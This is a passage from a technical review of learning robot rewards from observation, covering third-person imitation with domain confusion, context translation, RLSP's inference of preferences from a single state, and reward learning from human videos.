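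*Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever, 2017) was the first paper to state the problem in which a learner sees a teacher perform a task from a different viewpoint and is not told which of the teacher's images correspond to which of its own. Burnwal and colleagues note that this setting matters in practice because first-person demonstrations can be impossible to obtain.

### Why an ordinary discriminator fails

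A discriminator improves by finding any difference that separates the expert's data from the learner's. If all the expert's frames show the scene from the left and all the learner's show it from the right, the discriminator can be almost perfectly accurate using only the background and ignoring the drawer. Every learner frame then receives about the same low reward, whether the drawer is open or shut, so the reward doesn't help the learner improve.

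*Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2021) measured this effect on a simulated arm that reaches for a point. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the expert, a learner trained against an image discriminator scored 0.99 with matching views and 0.20 with the camera tilted by 14 degrees.

### Features that hide the viewpoint

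Stadie and colleagues split the discriminator in two. A feature extractor $F$ turns each image into a list of numbers, and a classifier $C$ uses those numbers to decide whether the behaviour is the expert's. They then add a second classifier, $V$, which receives the same features and predicts which viewpoint the image came from. The aim is for $F$ to produce features that help $C$ but are useless to $V$, an approach known as *domain confusion*. The full objective is

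$$\max_\pi \min_{F,C,V} \sum_i \mathrm{CE}\big(C(F(o_i), F(o_{i+4})),\, c_i\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{CE}\big(V(\mathcal{G}(F(o_i))),\, d_i\big).$$

Here $o_i$ is an image, $c_i$ indicates whether the expert produced it, and $d_i$ indicates the viewpoint. CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a classifier assigns less probability to the correct label, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second penalty.

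The function $\mathcal{G}$ performs the *gradient reversal*. It passes the features to $V$ unchanged, but when the training signal travels back from $V$ to $F$, it flips the sign. If $L_C$ and $L_V$ are the two penalties, the extractor's weights $\theta_F$ therefore change according to

$$\theta_F \leftarrow \theta_F - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_C}{\partial \theta_F} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_V}{\partial \theta_F}\right),$$

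where $\eta$ is the step size. $V$ still learns to recognise the viewpoint as well as it can, while $F$ removes whatever $V$ is relying on. Each round of training updates the three networks and then uses $C$'s probability of "expert" as the reward for a reinforcement learning step.

The classifier $C$ receives two images, four frames apart, because a single image of a point far from its target doesn't show whether the point is getting closer. GAIfO's discriminator receives pairs of states for the same reason.

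The method also needs recordings of failure from the demonstrator's viewpoint. Without them, every image from that viewpoint would be labelled "expert" and every image from the learner's viewpoint "not expert". The labels $c_i$ and $d_i$ would then be identical, and $F$ would have to help one classifier predict a label while preventing the other from predicting the same label. With failures included, the demonstrator's viewpoint appears with both labels, so $c_i$ and $d_i$ are no longer identical. The failures need not be serious attempts at the task, and Cetin and Celiktutan used random behaviour when they applied the method.

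### The 2017 experiments

Stadie and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, using images of 50 by 50 pixels. A point had to move to a target, a two-jointed arm (the "reacher") had to touch a target, and a cart had to balance a pendulum. In the first two tasks, the teacher's and learner's cameras differed by about 40 degrees and the target changed colour. The reacher's arm also changed length. In the pendulum task, only the pole's colour changed. When the researchers moved the camera in that task too, the method failed. They attributed this to the lack of a target point, which left too little information in the features once the viewpoint information was removed.

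Averaged over five runs, the learner reached a reasonable policy on all three tasks after an unstable start. First-person imitation did better, but not by a wide margin. A policy trained on first-person images failed badly when run with the other camera. Removing the viewpoint classifier hurt performance on every task, while removing the second image made little difference. The best gap between the two images varied by task, but four frames worked well on all three. Setting $\lambda$ too low slowed learning and left viewpoint information in the features, while setting it too high made the extractor destroy information so quickly that it was impossible to learn an accurate reward.

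These were simple tasks, and the method has not performed well on harder ones. Cetin and Celiktutan ran the original program on five further comparisons. They also added domain confusion to their own, more efficient learner, which allows a fairer test of the idea itself.

| Task | Original 2017 program | Newer learner, nothing hidden | Newer learner, domain confusion | Newer learner, information limits |
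|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, camera tilted | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Hopper | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Pusher | −0.02 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Striker | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.92 |

Only the first row tests a change in camera viewpoint. In the other rows, the demonstrator and the learner differ in body and colouring. Much of the original program's weakness comes from its slow learner, since five times as much training raised its score on the tilted reacher from 0.28 to 0.59. Domain confusion improves the score in every row, although the version without it also lacked the random recordings. The last column shows Cetin and Celiktutan's own method, which arose from an objection to hiding the viewpoint completely.

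### What disappears along with the viewpoint

Their objection starts from a toy example in which each image consists of two bits, one for the viewpoint and one for whether the agent is at its target. The expert is at the target in four of its six images and the learner in one of its six, so four of the five images taken at the target come from the expert's viewpoint. A feature that records being at the target therefore also gives information about the viewpoint. An extractor whose features must not reveal the viewpoint has to discard it, which leaves nothing useful.

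The conflict disappears only when success is equally common from both viewpoints. Adding failures recorded from the demonstrator's viewpoint can narrow the gap, but early in training the learner hardly ever succeeds. The 2017 method avoids the worst of this conflict because it penalises information about the viewpoint instead of forbidding it, which is also why $\lambda$ matters so much.

Cetin and Celiktutan instead set explicit limits on how much information the features can carry about the viewpoint. For the expert's and learner's images, the limit is 0.99 bits, just below the one bit needed to identify with certainty which of two equally likely viewpoints an image came from. For separate recordings in which both agents move at random, the limit is 0.001 bits. Neither agent makes much progress in those recordings, so any difference between the two agents' images should come from the camera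 or the body, and the extractor can safely remove it.

### A false match

A feature can contain no information about the viewpoint and still pair the wrong states. Suppose the two cameras face each other from opposite sides of the chest. In the demonstrator's video, the front of the drawer is at the right of the picture when the drawer is open and at the left when it is shut. In the learner's video, these positions are reversed. The demonstrator's data has 90 images of an open drawer and 10 of failures with the drawer shut. The learner is a beginner, so its data has 10 images of an open drawer and 90 of a shut one.

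The extractor might learn either of two features. One records whether the drawer is open. With this feature, $V$ identifies the viewpoint correctly 90% of the time, because most images of an open drawer come from the demonstrator. The other records whether the drawer's front is at the left or the right of the picture. The front is at the right in 90 images from each viewpoint, so $V$ does no better than chance. The left-or-right feature is worse for $C$, with an average penalty of 0.90 bits per image against 0.23, but it raises $V$'s penalty from 0.47 to 1.00. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.25, the left-or-right feature scores better on the extractor's objective.

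The reward is then backwards. Of the 180 images with the front at the right, half are the expert's, so $C$ gives each of them a probability of 0.5. From the learner's viewpoint, these images show a shut drawer, and images of an open drawer get 0. The learner is therefore rewarded for keeping the drawer shut. More training does not help, because a drawer that is always shut still looks much like the demonstrator's successes. The usual checks look fine, since $V$ is at chance and every success outscores every failure on the demonstrator's own recordings.

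Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a similar reversal for ordinary classifiers. They also proved that the error rates in the two settings, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, satisfy

$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_1, Y_2) - d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_1, Z_2)\big)^2$$

whenever the expression in brackets is not negative. Here $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is a distance between distributions, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the proportions of the true labels, and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the distributions of the features. If the features match perfectly, the second distance is zero. With open drawers in 90% of one set of images and 10% of the other, the two error rates must then add up to at least 0.27, however clever the extractor.

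Zhao and colleagues saw the effect when they used gradient reversal to adapt a digit classifier from one collection of images to another. Accuracy on the new collection rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the original collection kept improving. Cetin and Celiktutan looked for mismatches directly by pairing each learner image they examined with the expert image whose features were closest. Under domain confusion, the paired images in the pusher and striker tasks did not consistently show the object in the same place. With the information limits, the features appeared to encode the object's location.

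*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which a complete failure of this kind of matching looks the same as a success in the observed data. A few labelled images from the learner's own camera would reveal the reversed drawer reward, but third-person imitation is meant to work without them.

### Translating the demonstration

Another approach keeps information about the viewpoint and predicts what the demonstration would look like from the learner's viewpoint. Liu, Gupta and colleagues (2017) call this *context translation* in *Imitation from Observation*. The context covers the camera position, the background and the placement of objects. They train a model on pairs of demonstrations of the same task in different contexts. The model receives frame $t$ of the first demonstration and the opening frame of the second, and predicts frame $t$ of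 the second.

Inside the model, one encoder turns the source frame into features and another encodes the opening frame of the target context. A translator combines them into features $z_3$, from which a decoder draws the predicted image. Training penalises three things: errors in the predicted image, errors in reconstructing an ordinary frame from its own features, and any difference between $z_3$ and the features of the true target frame. The last penalty matters because the reward compares translated features with features of what the robot actually sees. For $n$ demonstrations it is

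$$R(o_t) = -\Big\|\mathrm{Enc}(o_t) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(o_t^i, o_0)\Big\|^2,$$

where $o_t$ is the robot's current image, $o_0$ its opening image, and $F(o_t^i, o_0)$ the translated features of demonstration $i$ at the same moment.

The encoder was trained only on expert behaviour, so it tends to produce expert-like features even from images of unskilled behaviour, which would lead to false positives. In simulation, Liu and colleagues therefore add a small penalty for differences between the robot's actual image and the translated one.

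The paired frames protect against a reversed match. A model that translated an open drawer into a shut one would produce the wrong image and be penalized in training. But the pairing relies on the demonstrations being aligned in time, which Liu and colleagues assume. The reward similarly requires the robot to keep pace with the demonstrator.

The method learned four simulated tasks (reaching, pushing, sweeping and striking a ball) from demonstrations in random contexts, while Stadie and colleagues' method and GAIL both had a success rate of 0%. The translation models needed between 894 and 4,500 videos per task in simulation, but 60 to 135 were enough on a real robot arm. The robot learned to ladle almonds into a pan from videos of a person doing it, and got 66% of them into the pan on average.

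The human and the robot used the same tool, and the researchers cropped the videos around the relevant parts of the scene because the method assumes that the learner's context comes from the same distribution as the demonstrators'. The experiments therefore show translation between camera positions and object layouts, but do not test most of the embodiment gap between human and robot.

### Choosing where to look from

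If the robot can move its camera, it can try to adopt the demonstrator's viewpoint. *SENSOR* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) trains one policy to move the body and another to adjust the camera's distance, horizontal angle and elevation. A set of discriminators rewards both policies for resembling the demonstrator. Their sensitivity to viewpoint, which ruins ordinary adversarial imitation, is useful here because moving the camera towards the demonstrator's viewpoint makes the images more alike and raises the reward.

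Huang and colleagues compared SENSOR with V-MAIL, an imitation method with a fixed camera, on simulated locomotion. When both started from the expert's viewpoint, V-MAIL had a higher return, 953 against 890. From three other starting viewpoints, SENSOR scored between 813 and 862, and V-MAIL between 36 and 116. The methods of Stadie and colleagues and of Cetin and Celiktutan failed from every difficult viewpoint. That comparison is somewhat uneven, because SENSOR's discriminators take actions as well as states as input, so SENSOR needs more than observation-only data. SENSOR also assumes that the expert's camera stays still, and in its tests the learner had the same body as the expert.

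The learner may instead be able to choose where to watch the expert from. In *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning*, Klein, Weinberger and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot learning to chop vegetables, where a side view shows how the knife moves and a front view shows where to put the fingers. They study the case where the reward is a weighted sum of features and each view shows a linear mixture of those features. They prove that a learner that matches the expert's totals for these mixtures in every view earns the same total reward as the expert, provided that the views together determine all the features.

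For other rewards, a learner can match every view perfectly and still fail. Suppose one camera shows only whether a cup is under the tap, and another shows only whether the water is on. In half of the expert's runs, the cup is under the tap and the water is on. In the other half, neither is true. The learner puts the cup under the tap in half of its runs and turns on the water in the other half. It never fills a cup, even though each camera records the same proportions for the learner as for the expert.

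Some viewpoints are uninformative. Chaudhury, Kimura and colleagues (2018), in *Injective State-Image Mapping facilitates Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that matching images is equivalent to matching states if every state produces a different image. They note that this condition can fail when an object blocks the view or when something moves along the camera's axis. A camera that looks straight at the chest of drawers comes close to the second case, because a drawer sliding towards the camera changes the image very little.

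### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Demo-JEPA* (2026) extends context translation to also handle differences between the demonstrator's body and the robot's. It translates a demonstration into a sequence of future states for the robot's own body, expressed as learned features instead of images. The robot uses these states as goals and plans how to reach each one with a model of its own movements, so the method doesn't train a policy on a learned reward. It needs only the visual demonstration and the robot's own experience. In simulated and real manipulation, it matched planners specialised for the setting, and it worked on unfamiliar tasks and bodies where earlier methods failed.

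*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) learns a reward from human video, based on how points on the objects should move. A real robot improved with ten demonstrations and an hour of practice. This kind of reward depends less on whether a hand or a gripper moves the objects.

Other methods match the views from the start. *MV-UMI* (2025) gives the human demonstrator a handheld gripper with a camera attached, so the close-up view is the same when a robot later holds the gripper. The device also records its own movements, so the method collects actions rather than learning a reward. *Learning to See and Act* (2025) trains a policy to pick informative virtual viewpoints for manipulation, also to choose actions rather than score them.

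Viewpoint still matters when a pretrained model supplies the reward and there is no demonstrator to match. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated humanoids on a hand-written reward combined with a score for how well a video fits a description of the task. With a single camera, the return on a running task ranged from 568 to 875 depending on the camera's position. The best position for running was the worst for a difficult sitting task, with a return of 452. A side view gave 724 on the sitting task because it showed the distance to the chair. Drawing at random from four cameras gave 749 for running and 757 for sitting, so the designer no longer had to know the right angle in advance.

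## Inferring what people want from a single state of their surroundings

Learning from video still requires somebody to film a demonstrator. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) tried to infer people's preferences from a single state of their surroundings, with no record of anyone's behaviour. People who live in a room have already arranged it to suit themselves, so its state is evidence of what they want, like the row of shoes in Jeon and colleagues' example.

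Suppose Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the reward depends only on reaching the door, the robot will walk straight through the vase. But Alice had been moving about the room before the robot arrived, and the vase was still intact. Relatively few ways of behaving in the room would leave it unbroken, so Alice probably took care to avoid it.

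This inference depends on knowing what would have happened without that care. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards, which is evidence of effort because it can't build itself. But dust settles on a vase without anyone's help, and a robot without this information might infer that Alice likes dusty vases. Shah and colleagues therefore give the robot an exact model of how its environment works and a hand-written list of features, such as the number of broken vases.

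### Adding up the possible pasts

Their algorithm is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s) = \theta^\top f(s)$, and that Alice acted for $T$ steps before the robot observed the state $s_0$. The probability of that state under candidate weights $\theta$ is a sum over every history $\tau$ that ends in it:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

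Here $\pi_\theta$ models Alice as *Boltzmann-rational*. This is the noisy choice rule from Jeon and colleagues' formula, applied to each action in turn, so she makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. RLSP adjusts $\theta$ to make the observed state more probable, using the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

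Each history contributes the gradient that inverse reinforcement learning would use if that history were a real demonstration, weighted by the history's probability given the observed state. When actions have predictable results, this gradient is the history's feature totals minus the totals expected under $\theta$ from the same starting point.

A small example with invented numbers has two possible pasts. Alice is now at a black door and the vase is intact. She is equally likely to have started at the window or at the bookcase. From the window, her only route misses the vase. From the bookcase, she can walk through the vase or take a detour that costs her 1 unit of reward. If $w$ is the reward she gets from a broken vase, the probability that she takes the detour is

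$$P(\text{detour}) = \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + e^{w}}.$$

This is 0.27 if she does not care about the vase ($w = 0$) and 0.95 if she dislikes breaking it ($w = -4$). The probability of finding the vase intact is then $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.27 = 0.63$ in the first case and $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.98$ in the second. An intact vase is therefore about 1.5 times as likely if she cares as if she does not. If the robot knew that she had started at the bookcase, it would be about 3.5 times as likely.

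The gradient at $w = 0$ is an average over the two histories, weighted by their probabilities given the intact vase. The window history involved no choice, so it contributes nothing. In the bookcase history, Alice broke no vases, but the expected number at $w = 0$ is 0.73, so this history's gradient is −0.73. Given the intact vase, the probability that she came from the bookcase is $0.5 \times 0.27 / 0.63 = 0.21$. The total gradient is therefore $0.21 \times (-0.73)$, or about −0.15, and RLSP lowers $w$. A stronger dislike always makes the intact vase slightly more likely, so $w$ would keep falling without limit if there were no prior favouring small weights.

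Real problems have far too many histories to list, so RLSP works forwards one step at a time. For each state, it stores the probability of reaching that state and the combined gradient of all the histories that lead there. The amount of computation then depends on the number of states, but the algorithm still has to enumerate every state.

### What RLSP inferred in small test environments

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid environments. The inferred reward is of little use alone, because it tends to be highest in the observed state and so encourages the robot to do nothing. They therefore added it to a written reward that left out something Alice cared about. One baseline used the written reward alone, another added a penalty for any change in the features, and a third used *relative reachability*, which penalises actions that make other states harder to reach.

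| Environment | Written reward alone | Penalty for changes | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple picking | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, running train in written reward | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
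| Batteries, running train left out | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the first room, RLSP inferred a negative reward for broken vases and a small, spurious positive reward for carpets, which lay on most of the routes Alice could have taken. In the second, a toy train ran round a track and would break if the robot stepped on it. RLSP gave broken trains a negative weight but gave no weight to the train's position, which changes regardless of what Alice wants. The robot penalized for changes immediately broke the train to stop it moving.

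The apple and battery environments required the robot to act. In the apple environment, the written reward was zero, but the basket held two apples that had not been there at the start. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket, and the robot kept picking them. In the battery environment, one of the two batteries was gone and the train was still running. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and that she also disliked batteries, because the two explanations are almost indistinguishable from that state. The robot delivered the remaining battery, an action the penalties discouraged as a side effect. Shah and colleagues question whether such inferences are always welcome, because a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it.

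With RLSP, the robot broke the vase in the last room. Alice had never had a reason to go near that vase, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it. When the researchers treated every starting state as equally likely instead of specifying where Alice had started, RLSP also accounted for routes that would have broken this vase, and the robot avoided the vase. The same change weakened the penalty for broken vases in the first room, as in the worked example, and removed the inferred preference for carpets.

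Results also depend on $T$, the assumed length of Alice's past. If $T$ is too short, RLSP learns little, because one or two actions could serve many goals. If $T$ is too long, RLSP still learns what to avoid, but it gets worse at inferring tasks. In the worked example, if Alice has crossed from the bookcase three times and makes the same choice independently each time, the factor of 3.5 becomes about 44. But if Alice has only two apples after 100 steps, she seems to hardly care about apples, since she could have picked many more. With the batteries, a past of 100 steps would mean Alice waited until step 98 to power the train, which fits no reward well. In these tests, a robot with the wrong $T$ did at worst about as well as it would have with the written reward alone.

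### Simulating the past backwards

A robot with continuous joint angles has too many states to enumerate. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sum over histories with a sample of them. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, simulates backwards from the observed state using two learned models. One, an inverse policy, predicts which action came last, and the other predicts the state before that action. Repeating this $T$ times produces a possible past.

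Deep RLSP then returns to the start of that past and simulates forwards with a policy trained on the current reward. The gradient is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\Big[\sum_{t=-T}^{0} \phi(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\Big[\sum_{t=-T}^{0} \phi(s_t)\Big],$$

where $\phi$ gives the features. If the current reward favours breaking the vase, the forward simulations break it, but the backward ones begin from an intact vase and so keep it intact. The difference lowers the reward for breakage.

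A neural network learns the features beforehand by compressing and reconstructing states, most of them from random behaviour. The reward still has to be a weighted sum of these features, because with a single state as data, an unrestricted network could give that state a reward of 1 and every other state a reward of 0.

Lindner and colleagues trained expert policies on simulated control tasks and gave Deep RLSP states sampled from the experts' behaviour. They then trained a new policy on the inferred reward and scored it with the ground-truth reward. The table shows scores averaged over three runs, with a single state as input. "Resemblance" is a simpler method that ignores the past and rewards states whose features resemble those of the observed state. GAIL received a transition, including its action, instead of a state.

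| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | Resemblance | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Half-Cheetah, forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Half-Cheetah, backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

One state was enough to produce recognisable running, but simulating the past did not help. The states include joint velocities as well as positions, so a single state of a running cheetah already shows which way it is going. Simulating the past helped more with unusual skills. From one state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and move slowly forwards, though it sometimes fell over. The resemblance method produced nothing similar. A close match to a jumping skill required 50 states. The researchers judged both skills by watching videos because their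 attempt to measure similarity was inconclusive.

Errors in the method's backward simulation accumulate, so pasts of up to 30 steps gave worse results than pasts of 10. The method also still needs a simulator, because rewards inferred using a learned forward model did not work in the actual environment. The rewards learned for the two skills worked under light optimisation, but when Lindner and colleagues trained new policies on them at length, the jumping became erratic and the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips.

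### Neglect, accidents and other people

A room may not reflect its owner's wishes. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so the mess is weak evidence of how tidy he would like it to be. Accidents cause a similar problem. If a cat broke the vase and the robot's model of the room contains no cat, RLSP has to attribute the breakage to Alice.

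RLSP also assumes that one person produced the state. If Alice shares a flat, an empty table may reflect her flatmate's dislike of clutter, or a compromise that neither of them likes. The model treats the observed state as the end of Alice's plan, so a robot that arrives the day before she moves house could infer that she likes keeping her belongings in boxes. People also value some things that they did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues point out that RLSP would not infer a preference for oxygen in the atmosphere, because humans did not put it there.

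### How rational is Alice?

Even when Alice alone arranged the room, the inference depends on how well her actions serve her preferences. Suppose she started at the bookcase and the rewards in the worked example are multiplied by $\beta$, the reliability parameter in Jeon and colleagues' formula. With $\beta = 1$, the intact vase favours the view that she cares by a factor of 3.5, and with $\beta = 3$, by a factor of about 21. With $\beta = 0$, she acts at random, so the vase is no evidence of whether she cares.

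The same choices can even support the opposite conclusion. Suppose Alice gains 4 from a broken vase and 1 from a detour, but tends to choose whatever is worse for her. She takes the detour with probability 0.95, just as she would if she disliked breaking the vase and tended to choose the better option.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made this a general result. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward into a policy. The observer knows the person's whole policy $\pi$, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and has to find a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner maps the reward to the policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$. Behaviour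 alone therefore rules out no reward. Observing an optimal expert in other environments can reduce the ambiguity left by shaping, but more observation cannot help here because the observer already knows everything the person would do.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any:

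- The person wants nothing, and the planner just outputs $\pi$.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes and 0 otherwise, and the planner maximises immediate reward.
- The person has the negative of that reward, and the planner minimises it.

Every valid pair contains enough information to generate $\pi$, so none can be much simpler than $\pi$. Each absurd pair needs only $\pi$ and a few extra lines of code. Any sensible pair $(p, R)$ also has a counterpart $(-p, -R)$ that produces the same behaviour and is about equally simple. A preference for simplicity therefore barely distinguishes what a person wants from its exact opposite. The result holds only for reasonable programming languages, since one could design a language in which the right answer is very short.

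Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that a sensible account has to specify the size of every human bias, and that people disagree about what is rational. This shows that the account is long, but not that it is longer than the shortest program for the behaviour. If people pursue preferences with imperfect planning, the shortest program might contain both the preferences and the planning, and the absurd pairs would then be slightly longer. Even so, this difference in length would do little to rule out the reversed pair, which adds only a couple of minus signs.

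They conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about preferences or rationality that observation can't supply. People must share some of these, since they routinely judge what others want and often agree. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption, and it is often systematically wrong. If someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would infer that they want to smoke.

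*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses a richer model of people, which allows for false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*. Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$, which gives nearby rewards disproportionate weight. In one example, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, reaching the café by a longer route that avoids passing a doughnut shop. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people shown the same choices, 54% also thought the person preferred the café, so their judgments are a rather weak standard of correctness. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not apply because the model considers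 only a few kinds of planner.

A less restrictive approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, starts with a Boltzmann-rational planner and lets it adapt to the behaviour of a systematically irrational person. Irrationality can be informative if the observer models it correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whichever reward they prefer, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

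A single state provides little evidence for distinguishing preferences from biases and false beliefs. Suppose there is an even chance that Alice wrongly believed the floor near the vase was wet, and that this belief would make her take the detour 95% of the time whether or not she cared about the vase. The evidence that she cares about it then falls from a factor of 3.5 to about 1.6.

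## Learning rewards from videos of people

A video shows the order in which things happened, while a single state of a room shows only how they ended up. Something-Something V2, a public dataset, holds about 220,000 short crowd-sourced clips of people performing 174 kinds of simple action, such as "closing something". Ego4D contains thousands of hours of video from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. The people in these videos weren't teaching a robot, so the bodies, rooms and camera angles all differ from the robot's. Researchers have turned such footage into rewards either by training a classifier to judge whether two videos show the same task, or by treating elapsed time as a measure of progress.

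### Judging whether two videos show the same task

Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, called their classifier DVD, for Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator. Each training example consists of three videos. The video $d^+$ shows the same task as $d$, and $d^-$ shows a different one. If $R_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the probability that two videos show the same task, training minimises

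$$J(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log R_\theta(d, d^+) + \log\big(1 - R_\theta(d, d^-)\big)\big].$$

An ordinary discriminator can succeed by recognising the background, but DVD makes this shortcut less useful by mixing human and robot videos. Each of the three videos is a robot recording with probability one half, so a human video and a robot video sometimes show the same task and sometimes don't. Visual similarity therefore does little to show whether two videos share a task. A fixed encoder, pretrained on all of Something-Something, turns each video into a list of numbers, and only the small network that compares two lists learns from the pairs.

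The human data covered up to 15 kinds of action, with 853 to 3,170 clips of each. The robot data consisted of 120 recordings of each of three tasks in one simulated scene. DVD doesn't need action data, but someone has to label every clip with its task.

To use the reward, a person supplies one human video $d$ of the desired task. The robot then plans with a video prediction model, which has learned from the robot's own undirected movements what the camera would see after a given sequence of actions. The planner samples many action sequences, predicts a video $\hat s_{1:H}$ for each, and gives it the reward

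$$r = R_\theta(\hat s_{1:H}, d).$$

The planner repeats the search around the best candidates, a procedure called the cross-entropy method, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence. The reward covers a whole stretch of video, which suits a planner that compares whole sequences.

Chen and colleagues tested DVD on a simulated table with a drawer, a tap and a coffee machine. They changed the colours, then also the camera angle, then also the arrangement of the objects. Adding human videos to the training data raised the success rate in these new scenes by about 20 percentage points on average. For new tasks, they removed all clips of the three test tasks from the pairs and measured these success rates, in per cent:

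| Training data | Close drawer | Turn tap | Push cup | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 20 | 9 | 32 | 20 |
| Robot videos only | 67 | 1 | 30 | 33 |
| Robot and 3 human tasks | 66 | 19 | 40 | 42 |
| Robot and 6 human tasks | 59 | 17 | 56 | 44 |
| Robot and 9 human tasks | 58 | 53 | 55 | 55 |
| Robot and 12 human tasks | 32 | 49 | 57 | 46 |

With only robot videos, the arm usually closed the drawer and almost never turned the tap, probably because it moved to the same area whatever the human video showed. Adding human videos helped it tell the tasks apart. However, the tasks were not entirely new, because the encoder had already trained on the full dataset, which includes clips of closing and pushing things.

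In a test on a real robot arm, the researchers replaced the file cabinet from the training scene with a toy kitchen. With human videos of six tasks, the robot succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts at a familiar task and 14 of 20 at a new one. It succeeded in 5 and 6 attempts with robot videos only, and in 10 and 9 with human videos of twelve tasks. Twenty attempts are too few to show that six tasks are better than twelve, but the gain over robot videos alone is harder to explain by chance.

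All these tasks involve coarse movements. The planner also chose among a limited number of predicted futures, so the experiments do not show what a policy would learn from long training on the same score.

### Learning how far away the goal is

Labelling videos by task takes work. In *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022) avoid it with HOLD (Human Offline Learned Distances), which uses only the frame numbers that come with every video. They specify a task with a *goal image* $g$, a picture from the robot's camera of the finished scene, and learn a distance $d(s,g)$ that should reflect how long a competent person would take to get from image $s$ to image $g$.

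They learn it in two versions. HOLD-R uses regression. It takes two frames of a clip, $\delta$ steps apart, and predicts $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i}\sum_{t}\sum_{\delta} \big(d_\theta(s^i_t, s^i_{t+\delta}) - \delta\big)^2,$$

where $i$ runs over the clips and any later frame may serve as the goal. HOLD-C uses *time-contrastive learning*, which Sermanet and colleagues introduced in 2018. It learns an embedding $f$, a function that turns each image into a point in space, so that frames close together in time lie close together in that space. For a frame $s$, a frame $s_p$ within 0.2 seconds of it and a frame $s_n$ outside a window of 0.4 seconds, the loss is

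$$\max\big(0,\; \|f(s)-f(s_p)\|^2 - \|f(s)-f(s_n)\|^2 + m\big).$$

The loss reaches zero once the distant frame is farther than the near one by at least the margin $m$. The distance to the goal is $d(s,g) = \|f(s)-f(g)\|$. This distance is the same in both directions, which does not suit events such as knocking over a tower of blocks. HOLD-R can represent distances that differ by direction because it takes the two images in order.

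Either version gives the reward

$$r(s_t, s_{t+1}, g) = -\max\big(0,\; d(s_{t+1}, g) - d(g,g)\big)/c,$$

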